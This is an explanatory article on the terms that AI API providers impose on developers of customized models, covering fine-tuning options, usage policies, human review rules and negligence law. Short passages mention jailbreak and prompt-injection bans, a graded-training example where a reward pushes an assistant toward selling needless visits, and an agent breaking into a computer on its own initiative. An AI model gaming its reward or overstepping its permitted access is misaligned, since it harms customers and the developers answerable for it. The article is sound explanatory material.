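# Due diligence standards that AI API providers impose on developers of customized models

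## Who is involved, and what does it mean to customize a model through an API?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and sell other businesses the use of them through an API (application programming interface), which lets the buyer's software send text to a model on the seller's computers and get a reply. Most buyers want something narrower than a general-purpose model, so they customize it by giving it standing instructions, connecting it to their own records or training it further. The sellers set conditions for making and using customized models. Those conditions and the law of negligence shape the due diligence that a developer owes, which consists of the checks and precautions to carry out before and after releasing a product.

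### The chain from provider to end user

The provider is the company that sells access to the model. The developer is the customer who builds a product on the model, and the end user is the person who uses that product. Developers often buy access through a cloud reseller, a company that rents out computing power and also sells other firms' models. A company can be both a provider and a reseller. Google, for example, sells its own Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude on the same platform.

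Microsoft bills and supports the models it describes as sold directly by Azure, its cloud service, which include all the OpenAI models there. Partners sell the rest through Azure's marketplace, and Microsoft lists Claude among these. Developers therefore have to check who sells each model, because the conditions are in the seller's contract.

The developer has an agreement with the provider, the reseller or both. The end user accepts the developer's terms and usually has no contract with the provider for that use.

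For example, a company that services gas boilers might put a chat assistant in its app. When a customer types in a fault code, the assistant looks up the manual, suggests a fix and can book an engineer.

| Party | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The text of requests and replies, and any training file | The model, its filters, the developer's access |
| Cloud reseller | The account, the bill, the traffic on its servers | The hosting, the account, the choice of models on offer |
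| Developer (the boiler company) | The whole app, the manuals, the booking system, complaints | Instructions, documents, tools, training examples, warnings on the screen |
| End user | The chat window and the boiler | What to type, and whether to follow the advice |

Where a reseller runs the model on its own servers, the provider may see less than the table suggests. Even full logs would leave out much of the context. If the assistant told a customer who smells gas to relight the burner, for example, the provider would see fluent repair advice but could not tell whether the manual was the right one for that boiler, or whether the app displayed an emergency number above the chat.

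### Forms of customization, from light to deep

The lightest form of customization is a system instruction, which the developer writes once and the app sends with every customer's message. The boiler company might instruct the assistant to discuss only boilers and to tell anyone who smells gas to leave the house. This doesn't change the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set in training and determine the model's replies. If the developer deletes the instruction, the model behaves as it did before. OpenAI let developers store such instructions on its platform, but set November 30, 2026 as the end date for that feature and told developers to move the content into their own code.

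Developers can also connect a model to documents and tools. With documents, the app searches a store of manuals for passages that match the question and pastes them into the request, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. With tools, the developer describes a function to the model, such as one that books an engineer. The model can then reply with a structured request to use the function, and the developer's software makes the booking. These methods also leave the model's parameters unchanged, but they change the risk, because a wrong output can now send an engineer to the wrong house.

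An assistant with a booking tool and an instruction about gas leaks acts differently from the bare model, which is why it counts as customized. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a post by a Microsoft engineering manager, calls instructions and retrieval powerful but says they "do not change model behavior", which is too strong unless "behavior" means parameters.

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by training it further on the developer's own material. Google Cloud advises developers to start with instructions and try tuning if errors keep recurring. The three main methods differ in what the developer has to supply.

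In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples, each containing a question and the answer the developer wants. OpenAI then updates the weights so that the model's outputs resemble the examples. OpenAI's guide to the method, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50.

Preference tuning trains a model on comparisons. According to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, each training example consists of a prompt and two responses, one preferred and one not. Training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred one and less likely to produce responses like the other. The method suits qualities that people can recognize more easily than define, such as a reassuring tone.

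In reinforcement fine-tuning, the developer writes a grader, a procedure that scores answers. The platform then repeatedly generates several candidate answers to a prompt, scores each one, and adjusts the model toward those with higher scores, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes. On Google's platform, a developer can combine up to 16 scoring functions with different weights. A function might check for an exact match, run Python code or use another model to judge the answer. Google Cloud says a typical dataset has a few dozen to a few hundred prompts. The result depends heavily on the grader. If the boiler company rewarded every answer that ended in a booking, training would push the assistant toward selling visits, whether or not the boiler needed one.

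The number of parameters that change depends on the technique. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes low-rank adaptation, which needs less computation because it freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on. It is also the default at Together AI, a company that hosts and trains open models. Where the original model uses a grid of numbers W, the tuned model uses W + BA, where B and A are much thinner grids. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin side of B and A is 16, the add-on holds 131,072 numbers, under 1 percent of the nearly 16.8 million in W.

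Whether the developer changes the model's parameters matters a great deal to anyone who has to supervise the developer. A reviewer can check a system instruction by reading it. If the parameters have changed, the provider has to test the tuned model and judge it by its answers, because nobody can tell from reading 131,072 numbers what the model will say to a customer who smells gas.

### What is on sale in late 2026

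Instructions and tools come with ordinary API access. Fine-tuning is a separate service, and OpenAI is closing its self-serve version in three steps. From May 7, 2026, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model on the platform could no longer start. On July 2, OpenAI cut off those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to create new training jobs from January 6, 2027.

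Models that developers have already trained keep working until OpenAI shuts down the base model they were trained on. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their "mini" versions for shutdown on January 14, 2027, along with every model that developers have trained on them. A model that a developer finishes training in the first days of January will have little more than a week of ordinary use, though OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity for longer. OpenAI gave notice on October 14, three months ahead, though its stated minimum for generally available models is six months.

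Training on graded answers ended earlier. OpenAI offered it only on its o4-mini model. The company scheduled the fine-tuned versions of o4-mini to shut down on October 23, 2026, according to an OpenAI email that a user reposted on the company's developer forum under the title *Deprecation notice*.

OpenAI says developers need tuning less than they used to. In an email quoted by the developer-tools company Tessl, it described newer models as "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models". A developer who started a forum thread about the email, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, wondered whether the aim was to save money, which could also be true. Other customers were angrier. One who replied to the reposted shutdown list expected to try Mistral, Chinese or open-source models before fine-tuning with OpenAI again.

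Microsoft sells the same OpenAI models and is ending fine-tuning more slowly. Under Microsoft's schedule as of mid-2026, existing customers can keep training GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and run the resulting models until October 2027. For everyone else, training on these models was to end in October 2026, when the base models retired. These dates have changed before. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, gave March 2027 as the end date for tuned GPT-4o models. It also mentioned hundreds of customers who had run trillions of tokens (fragments of words) through them.

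Microsoft's tuning list also has four open-weight models, whose makers publish the parameters for anyone to download. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists several of Meta's open-weight Llama models, Amazon's own Nova and Titan models, and only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024. The models Amazon added in 2026 were open-weight. In February, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026) announced training on graded answers for Qwen and for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family. Amazon also introduced a fine-tuning interface compatible with OpenAI's, which should make it easier for developers to bring over code written for OpenAI's service. A month later, AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announced a dozen more on a second Amazon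 platform.

Among the large sellers, only Google is still adding tuning for its own current models. Supervised fine-tuning for several Gemini 3 models became generally available on October 19, 2026, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* add Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20. Google's November entries for the newer Gemini 4 models do not list tuning among their capabilities. Google also began previewing reinforcement fine-tuning in its web console in September, according to Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers its open Gemma 4 family.

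The remaining providers are specialist hosts of open-weight models. Together AI sells adapter training and full fine-tuning, using examples or preferences, and accepts models that customers bring from Hugging Face, a public model library. Fireworks AI keeps adding recent models to its training service, but it has stopped running reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model on graded answers, for customers. It removed 70 older models from its tuning list as part of the same change. Fireworks customers who want reinforcement fine-tuning now write the training loop themselves and rent the machines.

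A developer who trains a model at OpenAI today uses base models from 2024 and 2025. Developers building on OpenAI's newest models customize them with instructions, documents and tools instead of training. Those who want to train a model have good reason to consider open-weight models, over which the provider has less control. A Together AI customer, for example, can download the finished model and run it elsewhere, so closing the customer's account would not stop the model from being used.

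### Why providers set conditions

An API provider may not be able to tell which of an app's users sent a request. Google Cloud addressed this on November 11, 2026, when it made safety identifiers generally available for Gemini. A safety identifier is an anonymous code for one end user, which a reseller or an app with many customers can attach to each request. The code lets Google trace a violation of its rules to one person. Without it, Google may be able to act only against the account, which would penalize every customer of the boiler app for one person's abuse.

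Harm to a customer can also affect the provider. An injured customer may sue both the boiler company and the provider, and a regulator or journalist who traces the bad advice to its source will find the provider's model. Whether or not a court would make the provider pay, it still faces the complaint and the publicity. The provider has technical controls, such as filters, but it cannot inspect the app and has no contract with the customer. It therefore writes a usage policy, a binding list of forbidden uses and required safeguards, into its agreement with the developer.

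A less flattering reading is that the conditions exist mainly to shift blame from the provider to the developer. Providers with either motive would write much the same clauses, so their checks and enforcement are better evidence of their purpose than the clauses themselves.

For the boiler company, due diligence might mean testing the assistant on a few hundred real fault reports before launch, including gas leaks, and reading the complaints afterwards. Rules for such work can be process standards or outcome standards. A process standard requires the developer to take a step, regardless of the result. OpenAI's instruction that developers conduct their own evaluations of a fine-tuned model has this form, since it sets no required score. An outcome standard requires a particular result, however the developer achieves it. OpenAI also applies an outcome standard when it assesses the new model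 after each fine-tuning job in 13 categories of harmful output and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail.

Either kind of rule can miss the danger in the boiler app. A developer could satisfy an instruction to evaluate the model with five careless test questions. OpenAI's 13 categories cover such things as hate, violence, sexual content and help with illicit acts, so a tuned model that directs a customer to the wrong gas valve might pass them all.

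## What do providers' terms require developers to do?

Besides the usage policy, developers must follow the provider's main agreement, which covers payment, liability and termination, and its service terms, which add rules for particular features such as synthetic voices.

Anthropic's rewritten *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on November 12, 2026, and OpenAI's rewritten *Usage policies* (2026) on November 20. The equivalents at the big cloud companies are older. Version 2.0 of Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct dates from April 1, 2025, and AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, last updated its Responsible AI Policy on January 13, 2025. Microsoft has since changed the wider contract that includes the code, and its *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists a November 15 clarification of the terms on responsible use of its AI services.

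A developer can owe duties under two policies at once. Anthropic's policy binds teams that use Claude through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock just as it binds direct customers (Cornelißen, 2026, *Claudes neue Usage Policy*). Amazon's policy also covers other companies' models on its platform, so a developer who fine-tunes a Qwen model on Bedrock owes Amazon the same duties as one who uses Amazon's own Nova. Microsoft also holds customers to its code when they use models it does not provide. In practice, a developer who uses Claude on Azure has to follow whichever company's policy is stricter on each point.

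### Four kinds of clause

Most of the clauses that concern safety forbid a use, require a step, require a result or call for evidence.

| Kind of clause | Examples |
|---|---|
| Forbidden use | Real-money gambling (OpenAI); tracking a person without consent (Anthropic); erotic or romantic chatbots (Microsoft); intentional disinformation (Amazon); services that under-18s are likely to access (Google) |
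| Required step | Human review of high-stakes actions (OpenAI); review by a qualified person (Anthropic); a channel for complaints (Microsoft); a risk assessment for consequential decisions (Amazon) |
| Required result | Machinery stops or holds a safe state if the connection drops (Anthropic); users are unlikely to mistake the AI for a person (Microsoft) |
| Evidence | Information about intended uses and compliance, on request (Amazon); documentation of what an autonomous system can and cannot do (Microsoft) |

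Providers' terms devote the most space to forbidden uses. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all ban child sexual exploitation, harassment and deception, but they differ on which lawful uses they allow. OpenAI prohibits political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic's new policy, by contrast, drops a ban on targeting voters with personal data, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). A campaign could therefore build a canvassing assistant on Claude, as long as it deceived nobody, but not on an OpenAI model.

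Providers' policies already differed in 2024. Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) compared the policies of 30 companies that make AI models and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Klyman warned that these differences could fragment the supply chain, and noted that companies also used their policies to deny competitors access to their models.

The latest revision of OpenAI's terms, for example, bars developers from using its models or their outputs to prepare training material for a model intended as an alternative to or substitute for OpenAI's. The rule affects anyone who customizes models, and it explicitly covers writing training data, scoring or ranking answers, and filtering someone else's data. It applies even if a developer does this work for another company and never trains the model itself.

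Suppose the boiler company has a year of good answers from an assistant built on an OpenAI model. Because OpenAI's fine-tuning service is closing, the company might want to train an open-weight model on those answers and switch to it. The new model looks like a substitute for OpenAI's, so the company would need an exception in its agreement. OpenAI says it has this rule because training on outputs can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. The rule also makes it harder for customers to switch. Anthropic's rule is shorter and broader. It forbids using outputs to train any AI model without prior authorization.

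Google has the bluntest rule on children. Its terms forbid developers from using the Gemini API in a service that is directed at under-18s or that under-18s are likely to access. Writing "adults only" in its own terms doesn't exempt a developer if under-18s are still likely to use the service. A homework helper would plainly break the rule. A general recipe app is harder to judge, because some teenagers cook and Google's terms set no numerical threshold for "likely".

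OpenAI and Anthropic allow products for minors, with conditions. Among other things, OpenAI forbids exposing minors to graphic content, promoting unhealthy diets to them or shaming their appearance. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* refers developers to a support article with additional guidelines for products that serve minors.

Some bans hinder due diligence because they cover attacks that a careful developer would want to try on its own product before a malicious customer does. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards. Anthropic forbids jailbreaking and prompt injection, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its rules, without its permission. Amazon forbids prompting a model to act in ways that violate its policies.

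Microsoft addresses the problem with a written exception. Customers may produce otherwise forbidden content to evaluate and improve their safety systems, and may test its generative services within Microsoft's rules for penetration testing (authorized attacks on a system to find its weaknesses). They can use the resulting harmful content only for internal evaluation and reporting. OpenAI's developer documentation encourages customers to attack their own applications, so the ban is probably aimed at people who probe OpenAI's systems uninvited. But the policy doesn't define the phrase, so a developer planning aggressive tests would do well to ask OpenAI first.

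### Human review of high-stakes decisions

All four companies want a human involved when a model's output could seriously affect someone's life, such as when a developer sells employers a tool for ranking job applicants. They differ on who that human must be and what they must do.

OpenAI forbids the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The rule covers decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. OpenAI names a dozen sensitive areas, including employment, but the words "such as" leave the list open. The clause does not require the reviewer to have any expertise, or require that job applicants be told about the AI. An employer that uses a model to rank applicants could presumably comply by having a junior employee look over the ranking.

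Anthropic asks for much more, including that a qualified person "meaningfully review" the recommendation before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it. To qualify, the reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, plus a license if the law requires one for the activity. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and remains responsible for it. The employer or the developer must also clearly tell the applicant that AI helped produce the decision, but needn't name Claude.

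These rules apply in 11 areas. Five concern advice to individuals or their money: legal, medical, finance, credit and insurance. The others are housing, employment, education and credentials, healthcare access, public benefits, and legal status. Anthropic's list covers only the areas it names, unlike OpenAI's, and it is specific. Under employment, it includes screening and ranking candidates, setting shifts and pay, and disciplining staff. Rijo reports that the previous policy had seven broader categories. One of them, automatically generated content for publication, is no longer on the list.

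Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications, but one may be more than a clarification for the seller of the hiring tool. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) had limited the high-risk rules to outputs that reach consumers, and excluded dealings between businesses. A developer that sold software only to employers could have concluded that the rules did not apply to it. The new text has no such limit and applies to anyone who uses Claude to make a recommendation in one of the 11 areas. It excludes business operations only if they do not advise or decide about a specific individual, such as a job applicant.

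Anthropic also lists uses that don't require human review. These include wellness tips, internal research, applying a fixed formula that leaves the model no judgment, and explaining how a medical condition works, as long as the explanation isn't applied to the person asking. Some decisions are also exempt if they are entirely in the person's favor, such as granting a benefit or paying an insurance claim in full, but a partial payment doesn't qualify. This reserves scarce reviewers for cases where a mistake would hurt the individual, and leaves insurers and agencies with the risk of paying too readily.

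AWS leaves the risk assessment to the developer. Anyone who uses its services to make "consequential decisions", meaning those that affect a person's fundamental rights, health or safety, must evaluate the risks of the use and then put in place appropriate human oversight, testing and other safeguards. AWS's examples include hiring, lending, medical diagnosis, and legal, financial and medical advice. AWS does not require a written assessment or a particular method, so two companies could sell near-identical ranking tools, assess the risks differently, adopt different safeguards and both comply.

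OpenAI separately prohibits developers from offering tools that give people tailored advice that requires a license, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Developers also may not suggest that the AI itself holds a qualification. A tax-advice app could satisfy the rule by having an accountant check each answer. It is unclear whether having one accountant approve the system instruction once would be enough.

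### Microsoft's eight requirements

Unlike the other three providers, Microsoft applies its requirements to every application that a customer builds with its AI services, whatever the stakes. A customer that builds a poetry generator has the same eight duties as one that builds a tenant-screening tool.

The first two requirements concern abuse. Customers must have measures to detect fraud by users, both at sign-up and afterwards. They must also put "strong technical controls" on the application's inputs and outputs to make misuse less likely. The third requires customers to disclose that AI produced an output, decision or action, so that users are unlikely to believe they are dealing with a real person.

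The fourth comes closest to a general duty of care. It requires that applications "are tested thoroughly, continuously", with appropriate human oversight, so that the customer can find and mitigate undesirable behavior. Customers must then give users a way to report problems, and must respond reasonably to the reports. The sixth calls for additional safeguards suited to the scenario. The seventh covers legal notices and consent for the use of data, and the eighth covers security, including strong user authentication.

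The wording of Microsoft's current code is stricter than that of its earlier *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, which required safeguards "as appropriate for the application and circumstances". Under the earlier code, a developer with a harmless product could argue that a given measure wasn't appropriate for it. In the current code, similar wording qualifies the additional safeguards and the degree of human oversight, but not the duty to test or to provide a channel for complaints. However, Microsoft asks customers only to follow the code in good faith, which presumably protects a small company that tries and falls short.

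Developers of autonomous systems, which make and carry out decisions with little or no human involvement, must also give people the means to monitor the system, detect anomalies and intervene, especially before sensitive or irreversible actions. They need controls that warn of failures and correct them. They must also document the system's autonomous capabilities, its limitations and how it reaches decisions.

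Under Microsoft's list, the boiler company would have to require a login, filter questions and answers, tell users that the assistant is an AI, and provide a button for reporting bad advice, with someone reading the reports. It would also have to test the assistant before launch and keep testing it afterward. The booking tool would probably need extra checks to stop the assistant from sending too many engineers to one house.

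### Dangerous gas advice under four policies

High-risk rules tend to follow the categories that regulators worry about, such as credit and employment. The boiler assistant fits none of these categories, but it could endanger a customer who smells gas by telling them to relight the burner.

Anthropic's 11 areas include pricing an insurance policy and grading a final exam, but not repair advice, so nobody qualified has to review what the assistant tells the customer. The company would have to disclose at the start of each chat or in the app that the customer is talking to an AI, as Anthropic requires for all consumer chatbots built on Claude. Anthropic's policy wouldn't specifically require the company to test what the assistant says about gas leaks.

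The requirements change if the company connects Claude to the boiler itself. Anthropic's new rules on physical actions apply when hardware acts on the model's output without human approval and can cause injury, for example by controlling an open flame or a pressure system. A qualified person must then be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The boiler or a separate controller must enforce limits on temperature and pressure, whatever the model outputs. Household devices are exempt only if the worst outcome is discomfort or inconvenience, so the exemption does not cover a gas burner, which can cause more serious harm.

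Microsoft's wording applies more easily to the bad advice. It forbids making decisions or taking actions without appropriate human oversight in any application that "may result in physical or psychological harm to an individual". Amazon's definition of a consequential decision includes those affecting a person's safety, which arguably covers whether to relight a burner. If so, Amazon's terms require the boiler company to assess the risk and test for it.

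OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions also mentions safety, but it is aimed at steps the software takes or decisions it makes, so it may not cover advice to a householder. The rule on licensed advice might apply instead, since many countries let only licensed fitters work on gas appliances. That would depend on whether local law also requires a license to tell someone by chat what to press.

A developer could therefore build the same assistant, with the same defect, and be in breach at one provider and compliant at another.

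### Results and evidence

Few clauses require a measurable result. The clearest example is Anthropic's rule for machinery, which an inspector could check by unplugging the network cable and seeing whether the machine stops. None of the four policies sets a maximum rate of harmful answers. OpenAI described its October 2022 revision as a move to an "outcomes-based approach", but the current policies contain no numerical target. OpenAI's tests of fine-tuned models have a pass mark, but OpenAI runs those tests itself.

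Some of the plainest prohibitions effectively require developers to achieve a particular result. Anthropic makes users responsible for ensuring that their agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) comply with its policy, including when an agent acts through a browser or a connected system. The clause makes no allowance for precautions, so if an agent breaks into a computer without permission, the developer is in breach however carefully the developer tested it. Cornelißen also reads the clause as ruling out the excuse that the agent acted on its own initiative.

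This kind of duty is strict as written and simple to state, but it gives developers less guidance than a required step would, because it doesn't specify how much testing is enough to prevent a breach.

Developers have even weaker duties to produce evidence. Amazon's customers agree to provide information about their intended uses and their compliance "upon request". This clause matters more at Amazon than it might elsewhere because Bedrock does not store or review customers' prompts or the model's replies, according to AWS's *Responsible use*, a guide to the first version of its Nova models. Asking is therefore one of the few ways Amazon can find out how a developer supervises a hiring tool.

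But Amazon's policy doesn't require anyone to keep records in advance, so a developer that never wrote down its risk assessment could presumably answer a request with a letter written afterward. Microsoft requires customers to document autonomous systems, but not to submit the documentation. It also asks customers who suspect abuse to report it immediately, with any evidence they have. The usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic contain no general duty to keep test results, review logs or complaints. This omission is surprising for a company that believes testing matters, since it could add the requirement in one sentence. Providers may have left it out because they would then have to read the records they received.

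### What is required and what is only recommended

Much of what a safety engineer would call due diligence is optional at OpenAI. *Safety best practices*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, describes these measures mostly with the verbs "recommend" and "should".

The page recommends red-teaming, which means attacking one's own product to find its weaknesses. Developers should test with both ordinary inputs and inputs designed to break the application, and check whether a user can steer it off topic or override its instructions. A human should review outputs before anyone uses them "wherever possible", and should have access to the source material needed to check them. OpenAI considers this review especially important for code and in high-stakes fields.

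"Know your customer", a term borrowed from banking, means finding out who is using the product. OpenAI says users should generally have to register and log in, and that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. It also suggests limiting the length of inputs and outputs, offering menus in place of free text, and choosing replies from a set of approved answers. The boiler company could follow that last suggestion by answering any message that mentions a smell of gas with a fixed emergency notice instead of a reply generated by the model.

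Microsoft requires several of the same measures.

| Safeguard | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the product | Recommended | No general duty in the usage policy | Required for all applications | Required for consequential decisions |
| Human review or oversight | Required for high-stakes actions, otherwise recommended | Required in 11 areas, with exceptions | Required, to an "appropriate" degree | Required for consequential decisions |
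| Telling people that AI is involved | Required for synthetic voices made from text prompts | Required for consumer chatbots and high-risk recommendations | Required for all applications | No general duty in the Responsible AI Policy |
| A way for users to report problems | Recommended | No general duty in the usage policy | Required for all applications | No general duty in the Responsible AI Policy |
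| Login or identity checks | Recommended | No general duty in the usage policy | Strong user authentication required | No general duty in the Responsible AI Policy |

A developer's duties for the same OpenAI model therefore depend on whether it buys access from OpenAI or through Azure. Microsoft's terms require a complaints channel and red-teaming, while OpenAI's usage policies do not. The model is equally dangerous on either service, so risk doesn't explain the difference. Microsoft may have more customers who expect such terms, and its code of conduct cites emerging regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, as a reason for its current design.

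In its Nova guide, Amazon advises customers to evaluate outputs for accuracy and suitability to the use, especially if end users will see them directly. If the outputs feed into consequential decisions, Amazon contractually requires customers to evaluate the risks and put safeguards in place. The requirement would cover a lending assistant that invents income figures, for example, but not a shopping assistant that invents product features, where only the advice applies.

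OpenAI's distinction between requirements and advice is less clear than its wording suggests. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, require customers to use the API "in accordance with the applicable documentation". The documentation includes the best-practices page, so one could argue that the terms turn that page's advice into obligations.

The argument seems weak for most of the page, because a developer who declines a recommendation has not acted against it. OpenAI states that safety identifiers "are not required", so it would be hard to terminate a customer for leaving them out. The argument is stronger where OpenAI tells developers to do something without calling it a recommendation, as when it asks them to consider whether a model is fit for their purpose. A developer that never considered this would have trouble claiming that it used the API as documented.

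Developers who ignore recommended safeguards can also lose legal protection. OpenAI promises to cover certain copyright claims against its customers, but not if the customer ignored or switched off relevant safety features.

### How much care is enough?

Even the mandatory clauses often don't specify how much care developers must take. Microsoft requires thorough testing and reasonable responses to complaints, and Amazon requires "appropriate" oversight. OpenAI's service terms require customers who use its personal agents to provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". Anthropic defines a qualified reviewer with some precision and asks that person to review "meaningfully", but does not define that word.

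A recruiter might receive 400 ranked applications and approve the ranking in ten minutes, or a second and a half per applicant. Even if she is trained, has the authority to change the order and is responsible for the outcome, most people would say that this was not meaningful review. But they would disagree about how much review is enough. Some might accept ten seconds per application, while others might expect a full reading of the top 50 and a sample of the rest.

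Microsoft's fourth requirement raises the same difficulty for testing. If the boiler company runs 300 fault reports through its assistant before launch, it might reasonably call that thorough, but it would be wrong if none of them involved a gas leak. A sensible reading of "continuously" is that the company should test again whenever the model, the instructions or the manuals change, and sample live conversations in between, but the code doesn't specify this.

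Providers have a decent case for leaving the wording open. A fixed number of tests would be too many for a poetry generator and far too few for a lending tool. It would also go out of date as models changed, and some developers would run only the required number. Someone who knows the product can judge what testing it needs better than a provider's lawyer who has never seen it.

The provider decides afterwards whether the developer did enough. Microsoft may withdraw access at its "sole discretion" from customers it considers to have broken the code. Rijo notes that Anthropic can now restrict an account if it suspects a violation, whereas the previous policy referred to learning of one. In a dispute, a developer would have to defend its interpretation of "appropriate" oversight to the provider that wrote the requirement.

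Providers also word their own promises vaguely. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* required the company to use "reasonable efforts" to notify customers before suspending them. It also required customers to evaluate outputs with human review "as appropriate", so neither side could have been certain what the other owed it.

Providers can write more precise terms, as Anthropic does in its list of exclusions. Under that list, explaining a diagnosis a doctor has already given needs no reviewer, but suggesting a change of dose does. Examples of adequate and inadequate testing would also make the terms clearer without holding every developer to the same number.

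### Who answers for what end users do?

Developers are mostly responsible for how their end users use the model. OpenAI requires its API customers to "ensure" that their end users follow the documentation, with no allowance for reasonable efforts. If a boiler company offers an app with a chat window and a customer uses it to write phishing emails, the company is answerable to OpenAI, even though it didn't write the emails or gain from them.

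The older text of OpenAI's Business Terms was more explicit. It made the customer responsible for all activity under its account, including activity by anyone who reached the service through the customer's application. The customer also had to cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims related to that application.

Anthropic's usage policy applies directly to people who use products that contain Claude, although they usually have no contract with Anthropic and may never have heard of it. In practice, Anthropic reaches them through the developer. Its Commercial Terms make customers bear the cost of third-party claims that arise from their users' violations of the policy. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reproduces this clause in *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. The copy recorded there in October 2026 is dated June 17, 2025.

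Amazon's policy spreads responsibility more widely, making "you and your end users" responsible for all decisions, advice and actions based on the use of its AI services. Read literally, this means the householder who relit the burner shares responsibility for the advice to do it. The householder never agreed to the policy, so it is doubtful that the clause could be held against them, and its main effect is to exclude Amazon from those responsible.

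Some clauses require developers to pass rules on to their users. OpenAI's customers who create synthetic voices from text prompts must require their end users to comply with its disclosure rules. Microsoft's terms are more detailed for apps that let members of the public copy their own voices. The developer must tell these users how it will use their recordings and make them agree to use only their own voice. Users must also accept that the developer can cut off their access immediately if they break the terms.

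For most other products, developers have to work out the equivalent themselves. At a minimum, the boiler company needs terms of use that forbid what its provider forbids, and a way to remove customers who ignore them, which a login makes possible. Safety identifiers also help. They take one extra line in each request and are about the easiest precaution a developer can take against losing its account over something a user typed.

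## What counts as reasonable care in law?

The API provider decides whether the boiler company keeps its account. But if the company's assistant tells a customer who smells gas to relight the burner, and the gas explodes, a court decides what the company should have done to prevent the explosion. The court would probably apply negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness.

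### What an injured person has to prove

In common-law countries such as the United States, Canada and England, an injured person who sues for negligence must prove four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty means that the law required the defendant to take care toward people in the claimant's position. The boiler company invites customers to ask about faults in gas appliances and can easily foresee that bad advice might injure them, so it would have trouble denying that it owed them a duty. Duty is harder to prove when the loss is only financial, because judges have long been less willing to compensate financial loss than physical injury. This helps developers of tax and lending tools.

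A defendant breaches the duty by taking less than reasonable care. For example, the boiler company might have launched the assistant without asking it about a gas leak, or ignored complaints about similar advice.

Causation depends on what would otherwise have happened. A customer who relit the burner before opening the app can't claim that the app caused the harm. One who followed the app's advice still has to show that reasonable testing would probably have exposed the fault. The last element, damage, means actual harm. A customer who distrusted the advice and left the house unharmed has no claim, even if the company did no testing.

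### When a precaution is worth its cost

Breach is usually the hardest element to judge, because a company could always have tested more. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit proposed a way to decide how much care is enough.

In January 1944, six barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug had adjusted their ropes. One of them, the Anna C, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose, so nobody noticed the leak. The court had to decide whether the owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended.

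Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if

B < P × L

Under the Hand formula, reasonable care requires a person to take a precaution when it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

Hand assigned no numbers in the barge case. He noted that the danger grows when a storm threatens or the harbor is crowded, and that the attendant must sometimes be able to go ashore. The court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours in a harbor busy with wartime traffic.

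Suppose the boiler company can spend $30,000 on testing before launch, which would cut the assistant's chance of a serious failure from 20% to 5%. Such a failure would cost other people $500,000. A second $30,000 round of testing would cut the chance to 1%.

| Testing | Chance of serious failure | Expected harm to others | Saving from this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | $100,000 | |
| First round, $30,000 | 5% | $25,000 | $75,000 |
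| Second round, another $30,000 | 1% | $5,000 | $20,000 |

The company owes the first round of testing, which costs $30,000 and saves $75,000. The right comparison is with the savings, not the full $100,000, because testing leaves some of the risk in place. The company doesn't owe the second round, which costs $10,000 more than it saves.

What counts as reasonable care depends on the product. At these probabilities, a $30,000 test is worth buying only if a failure would cost others more than $200,000. For a poetry generator whose worst failure would cost $10,000, the same test would reduce expected losses by only $1,500, and no court applying the formula would demand it. Cheap precautions are easier to justify under the formula. A fixed emergency notice for any message that mentions gas might cost $500 in programmer time, so it would be worth adding even if it cut the chance of failure by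 only 0.2 percentage points, which would reduce expected losses by $1,000.

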